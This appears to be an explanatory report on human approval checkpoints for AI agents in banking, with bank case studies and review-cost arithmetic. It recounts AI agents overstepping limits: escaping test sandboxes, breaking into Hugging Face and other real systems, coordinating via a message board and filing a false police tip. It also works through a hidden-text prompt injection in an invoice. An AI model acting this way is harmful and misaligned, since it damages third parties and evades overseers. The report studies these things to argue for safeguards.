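An institution can install SAFR through native integration, where the agent itself produces the record before each action, or through a gateway, where separate software intercepts the calls that existing agents make to other systems. Native integration can capture the agent's stated reasons and evidence, but the bank then depends on the agent to report them truthfully. Boksic cites the white paper's warning that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but internally consistent record. A gateway intercepts the real call, so the agent cannot misreport the amount or the account. But it may reveal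 less about why the agent made the call, and it gives no protection if the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

Boksic recommends comparing the agent's record with an independent record of the traffic. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the reasoning applies to any product that does this. A bank that installed SAFR natively could still route every payment through a gateway and hold any payment that doesn't match its envelope.

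### Three payments through SAFR

Suppose the bank gives its payments agent three rules. The agent can pay up to £20,000 automatically if the invoice is within 2% of the purchase order and the account is on file. Any larger payment, or any payment to a changed account number, goes to an employee. The agent can never pay a company that is missing from the client's list of suppliers.

The agent first proposes paying £4,800 for office chairs. The system confirms the agent's identity and finds that the invoice matches the order, the supplier is on the list and the account number is the usual one. The outcome is "auto-execute", and the payment goes out within seconds. If the bank had only just begun to pay this supplier automatically, it might choose "observe" instead, which would be just as fast but flag the payment for an employee to look at later.

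The next payment is the £36,500 for machine parts, and this time the invoice has a new account number. The amount alone is enough to escalate the payment, and the new number makes it more suspicious, because fraudsters often send genuine-looking invoices with their own bank details. The employee phones the supplier on the number in the bank's records, since a forged invoice could also list a fake phone number. The supplier confirms that it has changed banks, and the employee approves the payment. The system checks that nothing has changed since the request, then makes a single payment of £36,500 to that account.

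The third invoice is for £9,700 of consultancy, from a company that the client has never used. A line of hidden white text on the page falsely states that the client has already added the company to its list, so the agent records the company as an approved supplier in its governance envelope. The disposition engine checks the list directly, doesn't find the company and denies the payment, without anyone having to notice the hidden text. If the engine had relied on the envelope, the rule against unlisted companies would not have stopped the payment.

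The same rule would block a genuine new supplier until the client added it to the list. To avoid that inconvenience, the bank could escalate such payments instead. Either way, the agent must not be able to edit the list, or the next hidden instruction could make it add the company first.

### Which actions need approval, and what the approver sees

SAFR leaves each institution to decide what to escalate. IMDA's framework, which covers every industry, is more specific and advises approval for four groups of actions:

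- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
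- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a narrower list. It also requires approval before an agent sends money, but it lets an agent send an email and then notify the user, on the grounds that the user can recover from a mistake. IMDA's classification is more accurate for messages to outsiders, because a recipient can read an email before anyone corrects it. For an internal reminder, a correction is probably enough.

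IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs or raw data. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has guidance, available through LatticeFlow AI, that asks for three things on the screen: what the system will execute, why the agent chose it and what the consequences could be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds how to undo the action. Hsu and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource that it will affect, which for a payment would include the account. A request for the machine parts payment might read:

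> Pay £36,500 to the machine parts supplier for invoice 2291. The amount matches the purchase order. The new account number ends in 4471, but the last six payments went to an account ending in 0925. If the new number is wrong, the bank may not recover the money. Phone the supplier on the number on file before approving.

The facts in the approval request should come from the bank's own records. If the agent writes the whole request and has misread the invoice, it will misinform the approver too. An agent's explanation can still help when the action is hard to read. Tencent's CodeBuddy puts a plain-language description next to a complex command, so the user can see, for example, that it will copy a database without changing it. But the exact command has to stay visible, because that is what will run. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what led to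 its action.

A confidence score, which IMDA suggests including, can mislead in a different way. *Article 14 at runtime* gives the example of a risk score of 0.4. The score is useful to the approver if the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.45. But if the range is 0.15 to 0.85, the risk could be low or high, and an approver who sees only "0.4" wouldn't know that.

The answers available to the approver also matter. IMDA considers approve or reject sufficient for a simple action. If an agent submits a plan, letting the person edit it may be more productive. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects it. Writing one takes time, but it is harder to do without looking at the request. Finding out how often approvers notice an error, even on a good screen, takes experiments.

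### What changes when the maker is software

Much of the maker-checker rule carries over to agents, since whoever prepares a payment still cannot release it. Charltons Quantum describes SAFR's checkpoint as the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval, with code replacing the second person. The comparison is fair for routine checks, and code has the advantage of checking the thousandth account number as thoroughly as the first. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, while an employee might question something no rule mentions, such as a cleaning company that has started to invoice for machine parts.

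Replacing the human maker with an agent also leaves only one person in the process. Before, a dishonest approver needed a colleague to prepare the false payment. Now an approver who can upload an invoice or edit the agent's instructions may be able to commit the fraud alone. The bank should therefore separate the people who approve payments from those who control what the agent reads and does. For its largest payments, it could also require the "dual authorization" that JPMorgan Chase mentions, which would bring back a second person.

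Letting the approver edit an action causes a related problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a user approve an action, reject it, or edit its details and then approve it. Editing is convenient for a draft email, but an employee who changes the account number on a payment and then releases it has acted as both maker and checker. The bank could send the edited payment to another approver, or it could disallow edits and have the employee reject the payment with a reason, so that the agent has to submit a new request.

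Agents also make mistakes in a different pattern from clerks. A clerk who takes ten minutes per payment prepares about 48 in an eight-hour day, and a slip usually affects only one. An agent can prepare hundreds before the checker has finished the first few, and if it misreads the decimal point in one invoice from a supplier, it may do the same in all of that supplier's invoices. A checker who finds such an error needs a way to hold every similar payment in the queue, including those that would otherwise go out automatically.

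A checker can ask a clerk why a payment looks odd, and the clerk can remember a phone call or admit to a guess. An agent can also answer, but its answer is newly generated text that may have little to do with how it arrived at the payment, so the checker has to rely on the invoice, the order and the log. JPMorgan Chase wants that log to be complete enough to reconstruct who authorised each material action, under what scope, and how the authority passed between agents.

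## What do banks let agents do, and where does a person sign off?

Banks mostly let AI agents collect information, check it and prepare the next step, but require a person's approval before opening an account, sending a payment or making a trade. A few systems complete payments or trades without approval for each one, but they come mainly from payment companies and a broker, and they act within permissions that someone sets in advance. Most descriptions of these systems come from the banks or their suppliers, which publish time savings far more readily than error rates.

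### Source-of-wealth reports at Bank of Singapore

Before a private bank accepts a wealthy client, it has to establish how the client made their money, to avoid helping to launder the proceeds of crime. The relationship manager, who looks after the client, sets out the findings in a source-of-wealth report. At Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, preparing this report used to mean reading hundreds of pages of tax notices, payslips, property valuations and company filings. The bank launched an agentic tool for this work in June 2025, according to OCBC's *Private Banking*.

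The relationship manager gathers and uploads the documents, and the agents extract the relevant facts, draft the report and check it. Bank of Singapore (2025) adds that the tool tests whether a client's story is plausible by comparing it with benchmarks such as salaries and company revenues. Suppose a client says she saved S$4 million from ten years' pay as a manager. If the benchmark for her job is S$250,000 a year, she could have saved at most S$2.5 million, so the bank needs to ask where the rest came from.

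In its case study of the system, IMDA says the agents do narrow tasks and start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. It says they have no authority to make decisions about credit, onboarding or risk.

People check the work at several points. One review comes after the agents assess the income and financial documents. This early check is useful because a misread figure would otherwise carry through to the finished report. If the agents read a dividend of S$40,000 as S$400,000, for example, an implausible fortune could look plausible. The relationship manager then reviews and refines the draft, and internal review teams assess it as part of the bank's anti-money-laundering controls.

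OCBC describes the same tool as more autonomous in *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, a page about its corporate strategy. There the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", whereas IMDA's case study rules out "self-initiation of actions". The two accounts could both be accurate if a workflow starts the system and the agent then chooses what to extract next or which missing document to request. In both, relationship managers and compliance teams keep the final approval.

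The bank says that writing a report now takes one hour instead of ten days. It also says the reports are substantially more accurate, but it gives no figures for accuracy or for how often reviewers correct or reject a draft. The time saving is therefore much better documented than the value of the human review.

In July 2026 OCBC announced a second system, HELIOS, which starts work before the relationship manager has spoken to the prospective client. It collects and verifies information, maps the person's network of relationships and flags gaps. Relationship managers and review teams keep "ultimate accountability" for judgments and decisions, according to OCBC (2026). They base those decisions on a file that the agent has largely assembled. A reviewer can check the documents in that file fairly easily, but would find it harder to notice that the agent had missed a business partner.

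OCBC says HELIOS lets it open accounts in 15 business days, half the industry median of about six weeks. The comparison is with other banks, not with OCBC's own earlier performance, so it doesn't show how much time the system saves. The bank's head of legal and compliance also described the 15 days as a median the bank is "targeting".

### Payment repairs and client emails at BNY

BNY, a US bank that looks after $59.4 trillion in assets for other institutions, calls its agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that each digital employee is often a bundle of agents, which may run autonomously or semi-autonomously. They have their own logins and a human manager. In February 2026, the bank had 134 digital employees and about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees'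 and AI agents* (2026).

The most detailed description of their work is *The making of a frontier firm*, published by Microsoft, which supplies BNY with AI software. BNY's payments team used to correct thousands of errors a day by hand, such as missing country codes and malformed addresses. The bank had tried scripted bots, but they needed so much maintenance that staff were in effect doing two jobs.

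The bank's first digital employee for payments has one narrow task. It reads a supplier's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%.

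For 1,000 corrections, that would cut the work from about 92 hours to a little over eight. But Microsoft does not say whether the 30 seconds include the person's review, or how many corrections the reviewers reject. If the review is not included and takes two minutes when done carefully, it would add 33 hours, and the bank would save a little over half of the original time.

BNY follows the same pattern in other work. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled, a digital employee looks up the records, drafts a reply and queues it for a BNY manager. Clients who once waited days now get an answer the same day. In software maintenance, an agent can find a flaw and write a patch, but it must submit the patch to a manager for approval, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

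BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, has called these digital employees autonomous agents but has also said that human employees review their work, according to ABA Banking Journal's report from a banking conference, *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025).

Managers at BNY use a dashboard to track volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. In one case, reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's correct work because they were used to the old way of doing the job. The team responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining. A rejection rate is therefore an unreliable measure of an agent's errors, although a bank that dismisses rejections as habit could overlook real errors.

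### Advisers, investors and programmers at other banks

At the Swiss bank UBS, agents read meeting notes, account records and emails, and produce thousands of alerts a day for financial advisers, for example that a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs reinvesting. Unlike BNY's agents, they can also execute the trade or transfer the money once an adviser approves the transaction, according to UBS's head of AI product (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*).

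UBS still keeps a human in the loop, but a failed approval step there could lead to an unapproved trade, which would do more harm than an unreviewed report at Bank of Singapore.

Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management, Koren Maranca, said in July 2026 that people would always oversee the bank's agents and that the agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. The bank's existing agents help advisers with routine tasks. It planned to test assistants that would interact with clients at any hour, starting later that summer.

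Maranca's assurance about portfolios leaves open how the bank would check what these assistants tell clients. BNY's agent drafts a reply for a manager to approve, but a manager could hardly approve every sentence an assistant says to clients overnight. A wrong answer about a tax deadline could cost a client money even if the agent never touched the portfolio.

Goldman Sachs announced earlier in 2026 that it was working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to automate accounting for trades and transactions as well as client vetting and onboarding. Almazora's article includes no results and doesn't specify where a person signs off, so the announcement is evidence of the bank's plans but not of what its agents may do alone.

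Goldman restricts Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). One advantage of this rule is that the people who use the tools can judge the resulting code, so their approval means more than that of an employee who cannot read code.

BNY relies more on checks before an agent goes into service. Employees on its 40-hour training course must each build a working AI prototype, but an idea must pass sixteen steps, including review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations, before it becomes a working agent. These controls limit who can build agents and which agents enter service, but they don't replace approval of an agent's individual actions, since an agent that passed every test can still misread an address.

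In a July 2026 research note, JPMorgan Chase published results from historical simulations of eight investment agents. The agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, classify the state of the economy into one of four regimes and shift money between assets accordingly. Over roughly two decades of past data, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk. The best earned an extra 0.7 percentage points a year.

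No client's money was at stake in the simulations, so they don't show a bank letting agents invest without approval. The results may also overstate the agents' skill, because a language model's training text includes accounts of the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. A model asked to invest "in 2007" may use information that investors didn't have at the time.

JPMorgan's Derek Waldron also expects agents to stay coherent for hours, then days and eventually weeks, and to delegate work as a team manager does, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input*. A single sign-off after a week's work would cover many more decisions than BNY's review of one address. Banks would probably need reviews along the way, like the one at Bank of Singapore between reading the documents and finishing the report.

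### What surveys count

These examples come from large banks that chose to publicise them. Surveys cover more firms, but they rarely distinguish an agent that drafts from one that acts. Almazora cites a KPMG survey from June 2026 in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, though a pilot may never enter regular use.

The Handelsblatt Research Institute (HRI) in Germany asked 159 decision-makers in finance and insurance where their firms use agents. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reported the results in November:

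| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Advice to private customers | 37.7% |
| Business with corporate clients | 32.1% |
| IT | 31.4% |
| Fighting fraud | 19.5% |
| Compliance | 16.4% |

The compliance figure represents 26 of the 159 respondents. The low figure for fraud is surprising because banks widely use AI to detect fraud. Respondents may have left out older fraud models because they don't think of them as agents. Advice has the highest figure, but it could include agents that prepare an adviser's notes, so we can't conclude that agents advise customers unsupervised.

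The article's main finding, that critical decisions should stay with people, comes from interviews with experts, not from the survey percentages. The experts thought that agents could prepare checks, spot anomalies and run standard processes, but that qualified employees should make the final assessment of complex cases. This is a view about how firms should work, so it doesn't show how many firms require approval today.

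The Swiss technology company SPS, which commissioned the study, also had an interest in some of the questions. The study's title is about the potential of business process outsourcing, and 68% of respondents agreed that specialised outsourcing partners could help firms introduce agents faster and more safely. SPS's interest matters less for the figures on where firms use agents, which don't obviously favour outsourcing.

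Nils Abels, a Hamburger Volksbank board member who was interviewed, saw the greatest risk in trusting the technology too quickly. Abels warned that after several good experiences, employees easily come to assume the results are always right. An approval rule alone would not remove that risk, because the same employees would be giving the approval.

### Agents that finish the job without approval

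Banks let agents complete some minor actions alone. UBS advisers receive thousands of alerts a day, and there is no report that a person approves each one first. An adviser may act on an alert, so sending one is a final action, though a minor one. A mistaken alert does little harm if the adviser checks the account before calling the client.

Cases that involve money are rarer, and most of them come from outside banks:

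| Case | Final action | What limits the agent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFR payments and treasury | Routine transactions | A predefined mandate | Industry use cases |
| Ant International | Moving money from a business account | Set permissions | Product introduced in September 2026 |
| Robinhood | Share trades and card purchases | Not stated | Launched in 2026 |
| DBS and UOB with Mastercard | Card payment for an airport ride | Not stated | First live transaction |

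The example closest to ordinary corporate banking is the use of agents for payments and treasury work under SAFR, the Singapore design for checking an agent's action before it takes effect. According to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that these agents can execute routine transactions within predefined mandates.

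Suppose a company wants to keep £500,000 in its current account and lets an agent move any surplus to a deposit account in the company's own name. One afternoon the balance is £1.3 million, so the agent moves £800,000. If it has overlooked a £600,000 payroll due the next morning, the company will be £100,000 short until it moves some of the money back. The mistake is inconvenient, but the money stays under the company's control, so the task is much safer than paying suppliers.

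It is unclear whether any bank's own agent does this yet. The SAFR white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and the insurer Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore. OCBC and Bank of Singapore are the only banks among them, and the agent they are known for reviews documents. That fits another reported use case, in which agents review documents and generate structured assessments within narrow limits. The payment examples therefore probably come from the payment companies.

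The reported use cases for SAFR cover routine transactions, document review and drafting material for clients, but it is also meant for more ambitious work. Fintech News Singapore lists submitting trading orders, approving credit applications and settling insurance claims among the actions it could govern. MAS plans further industry pilots and sandbox experiments, which are trials under controlled conditions.

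Ant International, a payments company and one of SAFR's developers, has gone further by offering businesses an account that lets AI agents move money under set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). A business that lets an agent make payments of up to £100 each to three named suppliers takes much less risk than one that lets it pay anybody.

The other two cases involve agents that act for individual customers. Robinhood, a US broker, lets outside agents trade shares and make credit card purchases autonomously for retail investors, according to InvestmentNews. In Singapore, Mastercard worked with DBS and UOB on what it called its first live, authenticated agentic transaction there, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport, FF News reported. Authentication helps establish that a payment is genuine, but it doesn't by itself show whether the customer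 approved that fare in advance. One completed booking is also little evidence of how such payments would work in everyday use by thousands of customers.

BBVA's assistant can make an instant mobile payment when a customer asks for one, and no bank employee has to approve it. Bank of America believes that a human should approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

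None of these cases involves a bank's own agent deciding, unprompted and without approval, to send a client's money to someone else. Banks may well have such systems without publicising them. But they have been eager to publicise their agents, and a bank that no longer needed anyone to approve supplier payments would have a striking saving to announce.

### Older automation that already acts alone

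For decades, banks have let software make decisions in other areas without a person approving each one. When someone pays by card, a predictive model estimates the risk of fraud, and the bank's system can decline the payment in a fraction of a second. In algorithmic trading, a program sets the timing, price and quantity of orders and sends them to the exchange.

According to Bank of Singapore's announcement of its source-of-wealth tool, AI powers more than six million decisions a day across OCBC. If an employee took ten seconds to approve each one, the work would take about 16,700 hours a day and occupy more than 2,000 people. OCBC does not say how many of those decisions take effect without a person, and some of its AI tools only suggest investments or summarise calls.

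Banks let fraud models block card payments without human review partly because of the volume, but also because the decision has to be immediate. Suppose a bank's model blocks 2,000 payments a day, and a quarter of them are fraudulent, averaging £200 each. The model prevents £100,000 of fraud and inconveniences 1,500 honest customers, most of whom can confirm who they are and pay again. Reviewing all 2,000 at a minute each would take an employee about 33 hours, which a large bank could easily afford, but a shopper at a till will not wait for the employee to reach their payment in the queue.

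A mistaken trade is harder to correct than a blocked card, but banks still accept automatic trading, partly because prices can move before anyone could approve each trade. A person usually chooses the strategy or the overall order, such as buying a million shares by the end of the day, and the program splits the order into small pieces. Separate software rejects orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and staff watch the program and can switch it off. This is bounded autonomy with a human on the loop. The program can still lose a lot of money quickly if the limits are wrong.

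These systems can also take far fewer kinds of action than a general payments agent. A bank can test a card-fraud model on millions of past payments with known outcomes, and an attacker can't use an invoice to carry out a prompt injection against it. Past payments are a less complete test of an agent that reads invoices, searches email and fills in payment forms. And when a fraud model wrongly blocks a payment, the money at least stays in the customer's account.

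## Why stop an error before the action instead of correcting it afterwards?

A wrongly blocked card payment is usually easy to put right, but a company whose payment has gone to a fraudster may never get the money back. An employee can stop a wrong payment by refusing it before release. Afterwards, the bank has to trace the money and persuade someone to return it.

This asymmetry justifies a checkpoint for some payments, but not all. Reviews cost money, most payments are correct, and approvers miss some of the wrong ones. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how much of the money the bank could recover, and how far the error would spread before anyone noticed.

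### Which payments a bank can get back

IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk, together with the scope of those actions and the agent's autonomy. Payments vary a good deal in this respect. In the UK, the main methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | When the recipient gets the money | Can the payer get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between a client's own accounts | At once | Yes, by moving it back |
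| Direct debit, which the recipient collects | On the collection date | Yes, the payer's bank refunds a mistaken collection |
| Card | Usually within a few days | Often, through the card network's dispute process |
| Bacs, the system behind most payrolls | On the third working day | Usually, if the payer acts before the money arrives |
| Faster Payments | Usually within seconds | Only if the recipient agrees or money is left to freeze |
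| CHAPS, for large payments | The same day | Only if the recipient agrees or money is left to freeze |

Companies mostly pay suppliers by Bacs, Faster Payments or CHAPS, so an agent that pays invoices largely uses methods that are hard to reverse. A fraudster who receives a Faster Payment can move the money through several other accounts within minutes, so if the bank discovers the mistake when it reconciles its records that evening, the first account will probably be empty.

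An error is much easier to correct when the recipient is honest. A cleaning company that receives £1,350 twice will normally return the second payment or deduct it from the next invoice. A bank can therefore leave some duplicate payments to be found in an audit, but it needs to catch a changed account number before it releases the payment.

Different parties can bear the loss. When a card dispute succeeds, it is usually the merchant. If the payments agent copies an account number wrongly, the bank has not followed its client's instructions and would normally have to compensate the client. If the client forwards a forged invoice and the bank pays it as instructed, the client may bear the loss, depending on the contract and on which checks the bank had promised to make. UK rules introduced in October 2024 require banks to reimburse many victims of payment fraud, up to £85,000 a claim, but they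 cover only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and most corporate clients are too large to qualify.

### How one error becomes many

An agent's task can contain many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes twenty steps without an error is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

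About 18% of runs contain at least one error. To cut that share to 0.1%, the agent would have to be right about 99.995% of the time at each step.

Steps are independent if an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at another, which is seldom true of real steps. A badly scanned invoice might make an agent misread the amount, the date and the account number. When errors occur together like this, they are concentrated in fewer runs, so more than 82% of runs have none. Some errors do no harm, and an agent may notice and correct others. But an early mistake can also spoil later steps that are done correctly, as when an agent picks the wrong contract and then accurately compares an invoice with it.

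Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent that does something unexpected in pursuit of its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time. These can compound as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. For example, an agent might add a duplicate supplier record to get an invoice processed. The payment could be correct, but another agent might later use the duplicate record to pay somebody else.

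An agent's error can also affect many customers at once, because every copy of the agent can make the same mistake. Suppose 100 clerks prepare 100,000 payments a day, and each clerk gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. The bank would have about 100 wrong payments a day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose copies of a single agent do the work without mistakes, except on one day in 1,000, when a software update makes every copy misread the decimal point and all 100,000 payments are wrong. The average is still 100 wrong payments a day.

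A checkpoint is valuable on that day even if it covers only the largest payments, because the first approvers will probably see that the amounts are absurd and can then halt the remaining payments. But if the 100,000 payments go out evenly over eight hours and the approvers take ten minutes to raise the alarm, about 2,000 wrong payments will already have left.

### When a review is worth its cost

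A bank can estimate which payments deserve a review by comparing what the review costs with the loss it is likely to prevent. A review only helps if the payment is wrong and the approver notices. It is therefore worth its cost when:

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of review

The loss here is the money that nobody could recover afterwards. Dividing both sides by the two rates gives the smallest loss that justifies a review:

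loss > cost of review ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

Suppose the payments agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, an approver catches 80% of those, and each review costs £4. The £4 covers two minutes of an employee's time and a share of the software, supervision and phone calls to suppliers. The threshold is then £4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8), or £5,000. If the bank would lose the full amount of a wrong payment, it should review payments above £5,000 and release smaller ones without review.

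These numbers are illustrative, as are those for the bank's 1,000 daily payments below, which add up to about £6.2 million:

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Average amount | Loss prevented per review | Daily gain from reviewing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £5,000 | 740 | £800 | £0.64 | –£2,486 |
| £5,000 to £20,000 | 200 | £10,000 | £8 | £800 |
| Above £20,000 | 60 | £60,000 | £48 | £2,640 |

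Reviewing every payment would still leave the bank about £950 a day better off than reviewing none. Reviewing only those above £5,000 would leave it £3,440 a day better off, because checking the 740 small payments costs far more than the bank risks losing on them. This is why approval limits are so often set by amount, which is also easy for software to read and hard to dispute.

The £20,000 limit used earlier would be too high on these assumptions, since the bank would forgo £800 a day on the payments between £5,000 and £20,000. It would be about right if the agent made only one error in 4,000 payments, or if the bank recovered three-quarters of the money it sent to the wrong place. For a transfer between a client's own accounts, where the bank might recover 99% of the money sent in error, the threshold would rise from £5,000 to £500,000.

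The error rate also varies between payments. Suppose one in fifty payments to a changed account number is fraudulent. The threshold for such payments would be only £250, so the bank should send nearly all of them to an employee.

The same reasoning applies to a second approver. If the first catches 80% of the errors, 0.02% of payments are still wrong. A second review that costs £4 and catches 80% of the remaining errors is worthwhile when an error would lose more than £25,000. The true threshold is probably higher, because a forgery good enough to fool one employee is more likely than average to fool another.

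All these thresholds depend on the assumption that approvers catch 80% of errors. If they caught 40%, the basic threshold would double to £10,000. Experiments on human approval give a better estimate of the catch rate.

### Losses that don't appear in the average

The break-even rule treats a 0.1% chance of losing £5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £5,000. A large bank might accept that, because it makes so many payments that its losses come close to the average. A client that could go bankrupt from losing a single £5 million payment would sensibly pay much more than £5,000 to avoid the risk.

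Shared flaws cause a similar problem for the bank itself. If its errors come 100,000 at a time, a low average error rate doesn't help much that day. The bank may run out of cash, or of staff to trace the payments, before days with fewer errors can offset the losses.

Some losses also have little to do with the size of the payment. A bank that sends £800 to a company under sanctions could face a penalty many times larger, and losing clients' trust can cost even more. If one wrong payment in ten drives away a client worth £100,000 to the bank, each error costs an average of £10,000 more. That is enough to justify reviewing all 1,000 payments a day, even a payment of £1.

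Such a conclusion depends on a guess about how many clients a bank would lose over a wrong payment, which few banks can estimate precisely. They would do better to test a range of guesses than to rely on one. A bank can also route payments by type, sending every possible sanctions match to a person while letting a routine £800 invoice from a long-standing supplier go through without human review.

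### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The 0.1% error rate covers ordinary mistakes, such as a misread invoice. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases of another kind, in which agents took actions nobody had asked for and nobody noticed for days or months.

The most serious case began with hacking exercises that OpenAI gave its models to measure their abilities. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got onto the internet through a service for downloading software packages and used the same service as a message board. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these started looking for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one of them found leaked credentials for Hugging Face, a platform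 that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, nine days later. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

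An agent planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems recognised that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This is why the payment system, not the agent, should check for approval.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that it took to be part of the exercise. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran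 it, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure.

These models were mostly doing what Anthropic had asked, but they were wrong about where they were. The older Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, while the newest model stopped once it realised this. A payments agent could make a similar mistake, such as taking a live payment system for a test version. An approver who saw a real payee and a real account number would have a chance to correct it.

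Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January 2026, in its first search and found it in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In a case disclosed in October, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company said (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide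 Tip*, 2026). The police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

In the second case, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

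A software hold on anything the model sends to an outsider would have covered both cases, whether or not the instructions mentioned forms.

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | From 10 July | 19 July, through an OpenAI alert |
| Three Claude break-ins | The earliest in April | 24 July, in Anthropic's search |
| A fourth Claude break-in | January | August, in a later search |
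| False tip to the police | 18 July | Police learned of it on 7 October, from Anthropic |

The people affected were often no quicker to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins. In an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and outside researchers published the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. A bank that relied on correcting errors afterwards would need to detect them much faster, because even nine days is far too long to recover a Faster Payment.

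A bank would probably notice a missing £36,500 sooner than a stray web form, because suppliers complain when they aren't paid. The break-ins also happened in tests of hacking ability, where the companies had removed some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. The disclosures show that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but not how often this would happen in a bank.

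Counting incidents doesn't settle that either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It doesn't include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers in 2026. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the model tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs. But an agent produces many outputs. If the payments agent needed 20 for each of 1,000 daily payments, a rate of 0.01% would mean two such attempts a day. In deliberately difficult coding tests, in which evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for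 the older Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better still, and none of these figures comes from paying invoices, so a bank would have to measure its own agent.

Error rates from ordinary work are an especially poor guide to the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction in an invoice worked 1% of the time, an attacker who sent 100 such invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts. The employee who approves payments would then face a stream of carefully chosen bad proposals rather than the occasional random errors that the break-even rule assumes.

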